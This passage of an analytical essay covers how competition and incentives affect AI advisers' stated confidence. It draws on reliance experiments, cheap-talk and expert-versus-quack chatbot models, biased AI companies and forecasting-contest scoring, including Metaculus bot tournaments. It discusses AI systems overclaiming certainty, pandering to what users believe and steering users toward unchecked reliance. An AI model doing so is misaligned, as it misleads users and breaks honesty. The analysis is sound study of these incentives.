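The product of the two rates is a rough estimate of how often someone who receives a strongly worded reply would rely on a wrong one. It is rough because the rates come from different sets of questions. The label "overreliance" is also debatable, since relying on two thirds of GPT-4o's strongly worded English replies is not obviously too much if 89% of them are right. The label is easier to defend for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, whose strongly worded English replies were wrong 38% of the time. Both models date from 2024.

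Participants relied less on hedged replies and most on plain ones such as "The answer is", which contained no statement of confidence. So a system competing for users can gain their reliance by leaving out its doubts, without claiming to be certain. The effect of hedging also depended on the language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people gave Japanese hedges less weight and relied more on hedged replies in Japanese. A developer that used the same hedges in every language would therefore convey different levels of confidence to its users.

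An AI answer can also affect whether people will admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

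In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The rates were 44% and 3%.

A later experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, they averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the answers right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, participants averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. In effect, the advice led people to overclaim, with average confidence more than 60 points above their accuracy.

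Paying for accuracy helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When every question included a reminder of these stakes, the share of "I don't know" responses among people with AI rose from 2% to 8%. Among people without AI, it was 41% under the same stakes. Participants also asked the AI less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and were right more often. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

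These experiments used deliberately bad advice, and people might respond differently to advice that is usually right. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 answered most of the film questions correctly at least some of the time. Neither Marcoccia's team nor Rathi's asked participants to choose between a confident AI system and a cautious one. Someone might rely on a confident answer when it is the only one available, but still subscribe to a system that flags uncertain answers.

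### What buyers need to see before they punish overclaiming

Buyers can punish overclaiming only if they learn that an answer was wrong and remember how sure the adviser sounded. Participants had both pieces of information in the witness experiments and in the photograph experiments with free feedback. Users of AI systems often learn the outcome days later, if at all, and by then few will remember whether the system said "will" or "probably will".

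People don't always punish overconfidence even when they see outcomes, as the stock experiments show. Sah and her colleagues suggest several reasons why their participants did and Price and Stone's did not. Price and Stone's students made no forecasts and apparently earned nothing for choosing the better adviser, so they had less reason to track the advisers' accuracy. The gap between the advisers was also much smaller. An adviser who says 80% but should have said 65% is harder to spot than one who claims 95% confidence and has been wrong five times in a row.

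A buyer has to check many answers to detect moderate overclaiming. Suppose two systems both say they are 90% sure of every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 75%. A buyer checks ten answers from each and accepts any system that gets at least nine right. The buyer would reject the honest system 26% of the time and accept the overclaiming one 24% of the time. With 50 answers and a pass mark of 42, these error rates fall to about 6% and 9%. A company running a pilot can check 50 answers, but Moore's guessers had only eight rounds, which may partly explain why the advisers' mistakes hurt them so little.

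It also matters how easy advisers are to check, since people in the photograph experiment checked confident ones least. A published record of stated confidence and outcomes would save each buyer from having to check. It is less clear whether buyers would use such a record well. The University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarises a study in which people gave too little weight to good advisers, especially the best ones, even after the researchers told them how good the advisers were. People seemed to accept that an adviser knew more than they did on average, but not that the adviser knew more in the case at hand.

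## What theory predicts when advisers compete to be chosen

The experiments measured how people respond to confidence. Game theorists assume a more suspicious buyer, who knows what the adviser wants and allows for it, and an adviser who expects this. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own.

### One adviser with a stake in the decision

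*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser who wants to push a decision in one direction can credibly convey only coarse information. Suppose a cloud company's AI assistant knows how much storage a customer needs. Any amount from 0 to 100 units is equally likely, and the company has built the assistant to sell 10 units more than the customer needs. If the customer believed exact figures, the assistant would add 10 to the true amount. A customer who expected this would subtract 10, so the assistant would add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

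The assistant can still convey some information with two vaguer messages. Suppose it answers "low" if the need is below 30 units and "high" if it is above. The customer buys the average need in each case, which is 15 units after "low" and 65 after "high". When the need is exactly 30, the assistant's target is 40 units, halfway between the two purchases. When the need is smaller, the target is closer to 15 than to 65, so the assistant prefers to answer "low". It has no reason to exaggerate, because it could do so only by a lot. With a bias of 10 units, no equilibrium has more than two informative messages, and with a bias of 25 or more, the assistant can't convey anything.

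### Advisers who want to look well informed

An adviser who just wants the job doesn't care how much storage anyone buys, but does want to seem competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses advisers whose only aim is to be thought well informed. The adviser receives private evidence, without knowing how good it is, and makes a report. The evaluator later sees what actually happened and revises their opinion of the adviser, but this check usually doesn't keep the adviser honest.

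In the shop owner's customs example, suppose 90% of shipments clear by Friday and the adviser's private evidence is right 70% of the time on average. This time the evidence points to a delay. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the shipment clears falls from 90% to 79%, and an honest adviser would say so. But the owner can infer from "79%" that the evidence pointed to a delay, and the shipment will probably clear anyway, making the adviser's evidence look poor. If the evidence had pointed to clearance, the honest figure would have been 95%, so the adviser does better by saying 95%. An owner who knows the adviser would say 95% either way ignores the report and still believes the chance is 90%.

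In this two-outcome case, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the owner's starting belief is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, the adviser's evidence is too weak to outweigh what everyone already expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence comes in fine gradations, full honesty fails for almost any starting belief and almost any way of valuing reputation. In their main examples, advisers do what economists call pandering. They shade their reports toward what the listener already believes, because a surprising report looks like it came from bad evidence.

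So the basic theory predicts pandering rather than boldness, though the two can overlap. The customs adviser who claims 95% certainty while believing 79% is both pandering and overclaiming. When the evidence is alarming but the listener is relaxed, an adviser panders instead by hiding how alarming it is.

A rational listener knows that advisers shade their reports, so they aren't fooled on average, but they lose detail. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibria, the adviser reveals only whether the evidence lies above or below the expected value. Nobody gains from this loss of information, including the adviser.

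Advisers again have a reason to be bold when they know how good their own evidence is. Suppose deliveries usually take 10 days and an adviser's evidence points to 16. If that evidence is as precise as the general record, the best estimate is 13 days. If it is three times as precise, the best estimate is 14.5. Better-informed advisers therefore give estimates far from the usual figure more often, and an adviser with weak evidence is tempted to imitate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this temptation exists when evaluators take reports as honest best estimates. Its effect in equilibrium is less clear. In several of their examples, abler advisers are closer to the expected answer more often, because their reports are grouped with those of weaker advisers. AI systems fall somewhere between advisers who know their own ability and advisers who don't, since their estimates of their ability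 carry some information but tend to be too high.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, had people play this game in a laboratory and found that misreporting was pervasive even where honest reporting could have been an equilibrium. As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain. Evaluators had trouble working out how reporters behaved. Reporters did learn to tell the truth in a simpler version, where the outcome was highly uncertain and computerised evaluators took reports at face value. Nunnari concludes in Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable* that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be, not by the advice itself.

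In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main setting, each adviser reports as if it had no rivals. The advisers' errors are independent and each adviser's payoff depends on the abilities of everyone in the market, so one adviser's report can't change what evaluators expect to think of the others. But Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this result doesn't cover a market in which the adviser with the best reputation takes all the business. Buyers who pick a single AI system create roughly that kind of market, and winner-take-all rewards can have quite different effects, as they do in forecasting contests.

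### An expert and a quack

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study selection directly, with AI chatbots as their leading application. An expert who knows the answer competes with a quack who knows nothing. When the speakers are chatbots, the expert has access to the document or tool it needs, and the quack lacks it but can still write something plausible. A judge, such as a user or a paid rater, has to pick one of them and wants to pick the expert, while each speaker's only goal is to be picked.

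The true answer ω is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge starts at 50-50. Both speakers send a number at the same moment. The judge also has a rough idea of the answer from her own background knowledge:

s = ω + ε

In this example, the error ε is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. A smaller bound would mean a better-informed judge. If her signal s is 0.2, the truth must lie between −0.3 and 0.7, and any message outside that range must come from the quack.

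If the two messages are 0.4 and −0.6, she picks 0.4 and also learns the answer. If they are 0.1 and 0.6, both are plausible. Being closer to her signal doesn't make 0.1 more likely to be true, because every error within the bound is equally likely. If the quack's messages are spread over the range the same way true answers are, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, so the judge loses nothing by breaking the tie however she likes. But how she breaks such ties determines whether the speakers behave as she has assumed.

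Suppose she flips a coin. The quack then does best by sending the message most likely to seem plausible. A message of 0 is plausible half the time, but a message of 1 is plausible only a quarter of the time because her signal is seldom high enough to fit it. The quack would therefore always send 0, which is pandering again. A judge who noticed this would distrust messages of 0, including true ones, and the proposed equilibrium would no longer hold.

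In Hörner and Onuchic's solution, the judge favors the more extreme of two plausible messages just enough to offset the lower chance that an extreme message is plausible.

| Quack's message | Chance it is plausible | Quack's chance of winning if ties go to a coin flip | Share of ties the quack wins in the honest equilibrium | Quack's chance of winning in the honest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
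| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

Several tie-breaking rules have this effect. Under the one Hörner and Onuchic work out in most detail, a judge who sees 0.1 and 0.6 picks 0.6 about 67% of the time. The quack now wins 21% of the time whatever it says, so it has no reason to prefer numbers near the middle.

The expert has no reason to lie either. An expert whose true answer is 0.6 could say 0.9 to benefit from the lean toward extremes, but the judge would find 0.9 implausible 30% of the time, while she always finds the truth plausible. The advantage of extreme messages offsets the risk of seeming implausible for a quack, who doesn't know which messages are safe. It is too small to justify an expert giving up an answer that is certain to pass.

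With this noise bound, the judge can identify the expert with certainty 58% of the time. She is right in half of the remaining cases, so she picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she can't do better in any other equilibrium, by announcing a selection rule in advance, or by staging a longer debate. If the judge is well informed, with a noise bound below 0.25, she does worse when the second speaker can see the first one's answer.

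In this game, an "extreme" answer is one far from the expected answer, however certain the speaker sounds. The messages are numbers with no confidence attached. If most people expect a quotation to come from a famous author, a chatbot that credits an obscure one gives an extreme answer even if it adds "I'm not sure", while one that names the famous author gives a moderate answer even if it adds "definitely". The result therefore doesn't show that buyers should reward confident wording, or that doing so would keep anyone honest.

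The speakers also can't express doubt. A quack that said "I don't know" would reveal itself and lose every time, whereas guessing wins 21% of the time. So the equilibrium that keeps the expert honest also rewards the quack for guessing instead of abstaining, and such guessing is a form of overclaiming. The judge benefits because the expert's answers remain true and the quack's guesses don't cluster around what she wants to hear.

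### How much depends on the judge

The same game has many equilibria. In one, both speakers' messages are unrelated to the truth, and the judge picks at random. In another, the expert reveals only whether the answer is positive or negative. Hörner and Onuchic focus on the equilibrium that is best for the judge, but they don't show how the players would arrive at it.

The tie-break is the most fragile part of the equilibrium. The judge is indifferent in a tie, so she loses nothing by leaning toward the unusual answer. Hörner and Onuchic count this as a strength, because she never has to reward an answer that she finds less credible. But an indifferent judge also has no reason to lean by the right amount, or at all. If users flipped a coin or preferred the more familiar answer, advisers would pander again. Hörner and Onuchic themselves cite evidence that human ratings favour responses that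 match users' beliefs, which is the opposite of the lean their equilibrium needs.

The judge's own knowledge matters too. Her chance of picking the expert is 1 − e/2 + e²/6, where e is the noise bound.

| Noise bound | Judge identifies the expert for certain | Judge picks the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 67% |

A judge with no information of her own would be right only half the time, because the quack could copy the expert's pattern of messages perfectly. Competition between the speakers would not help her. Competition helps by making a judge's existing knowledge more useful, but users tend to consult AI systems on questions they know little about.

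Some changes to the set-up leave the expert honest but make the quack pander by moving its answers toward the middle of the range. Suppose the judge initially gives one speaker a 60% chance of being the expert, perhaps because it comes from a well-known company. If that speaker is the quack and the noise bound is 0.5, it sends only messages between −0.67 and 0.67, while a quack with the weaker reputation uses the whole range. Hörner and Onuchic predict that a trusted AI system without the necessary information will invent safer answers than an unknown one. They suggest testing this by changing what users know about a system's identity and reputation. The quack also moves toward the middle if true answers tend to lie there, or if the judge's errors follow a smooth curve instead of having a sharp limit.

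The argument for honesty also holds when the expert is fallible, but only if the quack's information is a blurred copy of the expert's. Two chatbots with access to the same database might fit this description if one retrieves less of it. Rival systems from different companies usually don't, because each has information the other lacks. Hörner and Onuchic note that their argument fails when the two speakers have independent noisy information. They also leave open what happens with more than two speakers.

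### Competing advisers with different biases

Hörner and Onuchic's speakers don't care what the judge does with the answer. Many AI companies do care, because they also sell products or advertising, or promote political views. They also set much of a model's behaviour when they train and release it, before a user asks anything.

A company in this position, acting alone, can give advice that is believable but worthless. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who has to guess a series of yes-or-no facts, advised by a single AI system that benefits from every "yes". Suppose a product suits 30% of customers, and the system recommends it to all of them and to three sevenths of the others. Then 60% of customers hear "buy", and the product suits half of them, so following the advice is no worse than ignoring it. Customers who follow it make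 the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if they never bought. Yachbes and Tardos prove that users gain nothing from such a system when the facts are independent of one another. When the facts are related, users can gain, but their number of correct guesses never rises by more than half.

Competition can make advisers reveal more information. Ottaviani and Sørensen summarise results by Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002) showing that, in the setting of Crawford and Sobel, a listener who consults several perfectly informed advisers at the same time can learn everything they know. Roughly, advisers who all know the truth should agree, so a disagreement exposes a lie. For advisers who commit to their behaviour in advance, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) identified conditions under which competitors reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, because an adviser can't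 conceal what a rival discloses. The assumption of perfect information fits AI systems badly. They often disagree because one of them has made an honest mistake, so a user who treated each disagreement as proof of lying would distrust good systems.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when rivalry among biased AI companies serves a user as well as one perfectly aligned company would, meaning a company whose interests are exactly the user's. Their condition concerns the companies' payoffs as a group. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be company i's payoff, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

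−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

In words, some weighted average of the companies' payoffs, shifted by a constant, must match the user's payoff to within ε. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. No single company's payoff has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

Their leading example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to do well but also gains when the doctor prescribes its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, and the gain is worth 0.2 to each.

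| Prescription | Patient's benefit | Payoff to company A | Payoff to company B | Average payoff | Average minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Drug B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Company B would steer the doctor toward the worse drug. But one company's gain from a sale is the other's loss, so the biases cancel in the average, and ε is zero. This depends on the doctor always prescribing one of the two drugs. Suppose the patient would do best with no drug, with a benefit of 0.65. The companies' average payoff from that choice is also 0.65, less than the 0.70 they average from drug A. Both companies gain from selling something, and part of that bias remains in the average.

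Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees, which differ in how the user deals with the companies. In the simplest, she consults all of them. If a perfectly aligned company could have taught her the best action, then in every equilibrium her payoff is within 2ε of what that company would have given her. For example, if that company would have given her 0.90 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.80.

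Another version of the result allows for a user who makes mistakes. She reports her current beliefs honestly during the conversation. At the end, she is more likely to choose actions that look better to her, but she doesn't always choose the best one. It is then enough that an aligned system could teach her roughly what each action is worth. She loses a bit more than 2ε because those estimates contain errors and her choices are imperfect. The guarantee also depends on other conditions, such as enough rounds of conversation and a suitable overlap between what she and the systems know.

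In the version closest to company purchasing, the user evaluates every system, works out what each would be worth to her on average, and deals only with the best. She again gets within 2ε of the aligned benchmark, this time without any assumption about who knows what. If she got less than that, any company could switch to behaving as an aligned company would, and she would choose it, raising her payoff by more than 2ε. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so no weighted average of the companies' payoffs would rise either. But one such average tracks her own payoff to within ε, so it would have to rise, which is a contradiction.

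This works only if the companies respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a court where the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's payoffs add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict without more information. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted. Even after combining what both tell her, the judge averages 1.67 instead of the 2 she would get with full information. So it isn't enough for a user to collect answers from several biased systems.

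### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of AI judgements come closer to a person's views than any single system does. They gave one language model 100 variations of a prompt to get 100 slightly different sets of ratings, then fitted the best weights. For films, where the target was the average rating by human viewers, the best non-negative weighting cut the squared error by about 75% compared with the best single variant. A simple average did worse than the best single variant. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the reduction was about 52%, but the "human" was a language model told to answer like an ordinary person. They found a similar pattern when they compared the answers of nine language models with those of individual Americans in opinion polls.

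They also computed equilibria for small artificial markets with up to six companies. The user's payoff never fell below the guarantee and was usually well above it. In most cases, going from one company to two improved the payoff significantly. These results support the mathematics and suggest that a handful of competitors may be enough.

However, the tests measured models' opinions about films or ethics, not the commercial payoffs of the companies that sell them. They also didn't include stated confidence or any gain from sounding sure. Users have no reason to expect the biases of real companies to cancel as neatly as the drug companies' do.

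### When buyers see only claims

In Collina and colleagues' model, the user knows how each system behaves before she decides how to use it. When she chooses a single system, she also knows exactly what each would be worth to her. The results depend heavily on that knowledge. If companies cared only about being chosen, and two or more of them could build an equally useful system, her knowledge would be enough to make them offer their best, even without the convex-hull condition, because any company that offered less would lose her to a rival.

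The proof assumes that a company wins the user if it switches to aligned behaviour. This assumption fails if she sees only what systems claim about themselves, because a company that improves its answers and states its doubts honestly may lose her to one that does neither. A pilot project restores part of the guarantee by giving her an estimate of each system's value. But the estimates are noisy, and picking the system with the highest one brings back the optimizer's curse. Using a system repeatedly can also help her learn how it behaves.

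Better measurement doesn't remove a bias that all the companies share. Suppose each company's payoff is the user's benefit plus 0.2 whenever she relies on an answer without checking it. Every company then gains from making her feel surer than she should. Because the bonus is the same for all of them, averaging their payoffs doesn't reduce it. The best constant is −0.1, which leaves an ε of 0.1, and the guarantee allows her to end up as much as 0.2 below the aligned benchmark. That figure would be the same with a hundred such companies.

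It would change if one company had the opposite interest. A firm that also sells human review, for instance, might earn 0.2 less when users rely on answers without checking them. Putting half the weight on that firm and half on the others would cancel the shared bias and reduce ε to zero, however many others there were. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the companies' biases point in different directions, and adding more companies that all profit from unchecked reliance would not protect the user any better.

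## Why forecasting contests reward extreme probabilities, and how to prevent it

In a forecasting contest, forecasters report probabilities, and the organiser later scores them against what happened. The scoring rule is usually proper, which means forecasters can expect the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. But most contests give the prize to whoever has the highest total score. Forecasters can often improve their chance of winning by extremising, or reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

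### When only the top score wins

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters, here called Ana and Ben, predict a single event. Ana believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben believes 90%. If both report honestly, the quadratic rule gives Ben the higher score if the event happens (0.99 against 0.96) and Ana the higher score if it doesn't (0.36 against 0.19). Ana therefore believes she has a 20% chance of winning. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which by her own belief raises her chance to 80%.

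Reporting 95% lowers Ana's expected score only from 0.84 to 0.82. Ben has the same reason to report a higher probability than Ana, and both may end up at 100%. Neither would then want to lower their report, because a lower report would win only if the event didn't happen, while staying at 100% gives each a 50% chance of winning if a coin flip breaks the tie. The organiser would then have two reports of 100% from people who weren't certain. A different proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because every proper scoring rule gives the higher report the higher score when the event happens.

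Real forecasters often care about accuracy as well as winning. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who want both a good score and a higher score than their rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. In Ana's case, a report just above 90% would lower her expected score by 0.01 but raise her chance of winning by 60 percentage points. If she knew Ben's report, a bonus for winning worth less than 2% of a perfect score would be enough to tempt her.

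As a result, well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident in contest data. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision-maker who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it and still be well calibrated. They also proposed a "joint" scoring rule, based on sharing business among the forecasters, that makes honest reporting the best strategy again.

### Standing out from a crowd

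A large field gives forecasters another reason to exaggerate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) contrasts forecasters who want to seem well informed with those who enter a ranked contest, such as the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The first group is tempted to shade forecasts toward what listeners already believe. In a winner-take-all contest with very many entrants, an honest forecast is the most likely to be right, but a forecaster who correctly predicts an ordinary outcome shares the win with many others, while one who correctly predicts an unusual outcome shares it with few. In equilibrium, forecasters balance these two considerations by giving their own evidence more weight than an honest estimate would.

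In the earlier delivery example, the usual time was 10 days and the adviser's evidence, which was equally precise, pointed to 16, so the honest estimate was 13. Applying Ottaviani and Sørensen's model here gives a contest forecast of about 13.7 days. Someone who takes that forecast at face value would expect too long a delay, but a listener who knows the rules of the contest could work back from 13.7 to the evidence of 16, and then to the honest estimate of 13.

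If forecasters exaggerate in this way, high forecasts should tend to be too high and low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies that found this pattern in professional forecasts. The pattern fits the contest theory, but forecasters who trusted their own evidence too much would also produce it.

Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict the US college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants could submit up to two models, each giving a probability for every possible pairing of teams. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, Landgraf said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with "the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five.

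One winner's account shows two problems for the organiser, though it doesn't show how common this practice is. The winning entry may not contain anyone's honest probabilities, and some of a capable forecaster's time went into modelling rivals rather than basketball. Employers also use Kaggle rankings to decide whom to hire, so the same incentives affect how buyers choose advisers.

### When the leader plays safe

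Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that dishonest reporting can still benefit a forecaster when a contest has enough questions for luck to average out, contrary to what many organisers assume. In their counterexample, the best forecaster misreports by hedging, which means giving more moderate probabilities than she believes.

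Each question in the example is a toss of a biased coin. One expert knows which way each coin leans, while her rivals believe the chance is 50% every time. Suppose each coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. If the expert reports 90%, she outscores a rival who says 50% only if more than 70% of the coins land as favoured. If she reports 70%, halfway between her belief and the rival's, she needs only more than 60% to do so. Reporting 70% lowers her expected score, but it also lowers her risk of losing.

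| Number of questions | Chance the expert loses if she reports 90% | Chance she loses if she reports 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 0.08% | 0.0006% |

Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more questions, reporting 70% beats any strategy that stays within about four points of the truth, as long as the rivals also report nearly honestly. So this contest has no nearly honest equilibrium, however many questions the organiser adds. But the expert gains very little by hedging, as the table shows: with 32 questions, hedging by 20 points raises her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a small payment for accuracy would probably persuade her to report honestly.

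With only one question, the expert also reports an extreme probability. Her rival's best strategy is to report 0% or 100% at random. The expert then wins 70% of the time if she reports 100%, compared with 50% if she reports the 90% she believes.

Two forecasters have more reason to be honest when they are closely matched. Monroe and colleagues prove that both will report nearly truthfully if each thinks their chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. In that range, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. Maximising the chance of winning is therefore close to maximising expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. More questions bring reports closer to the truth, but only while the two remain evenly matched. Over a very long contest, even a small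 difference in skill pushes their chances of winning outside that range.

Most contests have more than two serious entrants. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that good forecasters in a larger leading group will still extremise, because each has to beat the best of the others. Suppose equally skilled forecasters have total scores that vary independently through luck. One takes a gamble that raises the standard deviation of their total by half and lowers their expected total by a fifth of the original standard deviation. Against a single rival, the gamble cuts their chance of winning from 50% to 46%. Against nine rivals, it raises their chance from 10% to 15%.

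Organisers can weaken these incentives by revealing less on the leaderboard during the contest, since forecasters gamble when they know they are far behind and hedge when they know they are far ahead. Monroe and colleagues also conjecture that the best forecaster will usually still win if the contest has many questions. If so, an ordinary contest may be a reasonable way to choose whom to hire, even when the probabilities it collects are unreliable.

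### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues restore honesty by drawing the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. They call the method ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. For one event and n forecasters, with scores between 0 and 1,

chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others'. The chances always add up to 1. The table shows how Ana's chance of winning depends on her report when Ben reports 90%, calculated using her own belief of 80%.

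| Ana's report | Highest score wins | ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.460 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.505 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.494 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.485 |

Under ELF, Ana's report affects only her own score, and her chance of winning rises linearly with that score. Reporting honestly gives her the highest expected score, and so the best chance of winning. She doesn't need to know anything about Ben. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because there is only one prize and a bigger chance of winning it is always better.

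*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of subtracting the other forecasters' average score, and used it to set payments between forecasters. A lottery that looks simpler would set each forecaster's chance of winning to their score divided by the total of all scores. But that total can differ between outcomes, so the same score would give a better chance of winning under some outcomes than others. Witkowski and colleagues show that forecasters would then bias their reports toward the less likely outcome.

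Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best for every belief, so some randomness is unavoidable. For example, when the highest score wins, Ana's reports of 50% and 80% win in the same case, so she has no reason to prefer the honest one. Every rule without a lottery has this problem because, once Ben has reported, each report Ana could make leads to one of only four patterns: she always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Her belief could be any number from 0 to 1, so many different reports must lead to the same pattern. With more events there are more patterns, but still a finite number.

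The lottery often fails to pick the best forecaster. If the event's true chance is 80%, Ana is more accurate than Ben, yet she wins only 50.5% of the time. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no rule that rewards honest forecasts can favor the better forecaster more strongly. In larger contests with n entrants, no entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time.

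### What honesty costs over many questions

With many questions, the organiser can do better by holding a separate ELF lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues call this version I-ELF. If the questions are independent, forecasters maximise their chance of the prize by maximising their chance of winning each lottery, which they still do by reporting the probabilities they believe. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

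The lottery method can need a very large number of questions to pick out the best forecaster, though. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, consider one perfect forecaster competing against rivals who are completely wrong on every question. With 100 entrants and 100 questions, the perfect forecaster wins two lotteries on average, and each rival wins about one. But the luckiest of the 99 rivals will usually win four, so one of them would usually win the contest. An ordinary highest-score contest would pick the perfect forecaster every time.

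Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n. Going from 100 entrants to 10,000 would raise it about 200-fold. They get a much better result by accepting reports that are only nearly honest. In one such method, the organiser draws a single winner, with chances proportional to

exp(η × total score)

where η sets how strongly the lottery favours high scores. A small η keeps reports close to the truth but requires more questions to identify the best forecaster. For a given standard of honesty and accuracy, the number of questions grows only with log n, so it would merely double between 100 and 10,000 entrants.

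I-ELF also depends on the questions being independent. Suppose Ana and Ben face thousands of copies of the same question. If Ana reports 80% and the event happens, she has a 48.5% chance in each lottery, and Ben will almost certainly win more of them. If she had reported 100%, her chance in each would have been 50.5%, and she would almost certainly have won more than Ben. With enough copies, the contest has the same incentives as one in which the highest score wins. Real questions are rarely copies, but many may depend on the same election or interest-rate decision. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) favors the family of methods that includes the exponential lottery for such cases, partly because I-ELF is likely to need even more questions.

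### How Metaculus pays AI forecasters

A contest that pays cash can divide the prize, so it doesn't have to rely on a lottery. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which developers enter AI forecasting systems, or "bots", for a share of a prize pool. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, 297 scored questions and $50,000 in prizes.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out the standard rules, which apply unless a tournament has its own. The basic score, also a proper scoring rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A "peer score" is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's score and the other forecasters' scores on the same question, so, as in ELF, forecasters do well by scoring above the others' average. Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to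 the square of that sum. Entrants with a negative total get nothing.

The squaring is a compromise between rewarding the best forecasters and encouraging others to take part. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to the totals would have given everyone a very small share. The previous rule used an exponential, which gives nearly all the money to one person when there are many questions. When Metaculus recalculated past tournaments under the new rule, the top forecaster's average share fell from 41% to 21%. Sempere and Lawsen had criticised earlier Metaculus tournaments for rewarding people who distorted their probabilities to win one of the few prizes.

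According to Metaculus, the new method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The spring results support this, at least for the leading bots. The average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus its variance, so a gamble that raises the variance increases the expected prize a little. The winner, GreeneiBot2, scored 5,442 points over 288 questions, and the margin of error in Metaculus' results implies that its scores varied by about 32 points from question to question. The variance of its total was therefore about 1% of the square of that total. If GreeneiBot2 had made its scores 10% more variable, its expected prize would have risen by about 0.2%, and losing six points from its expected total would have cancelled that gain.

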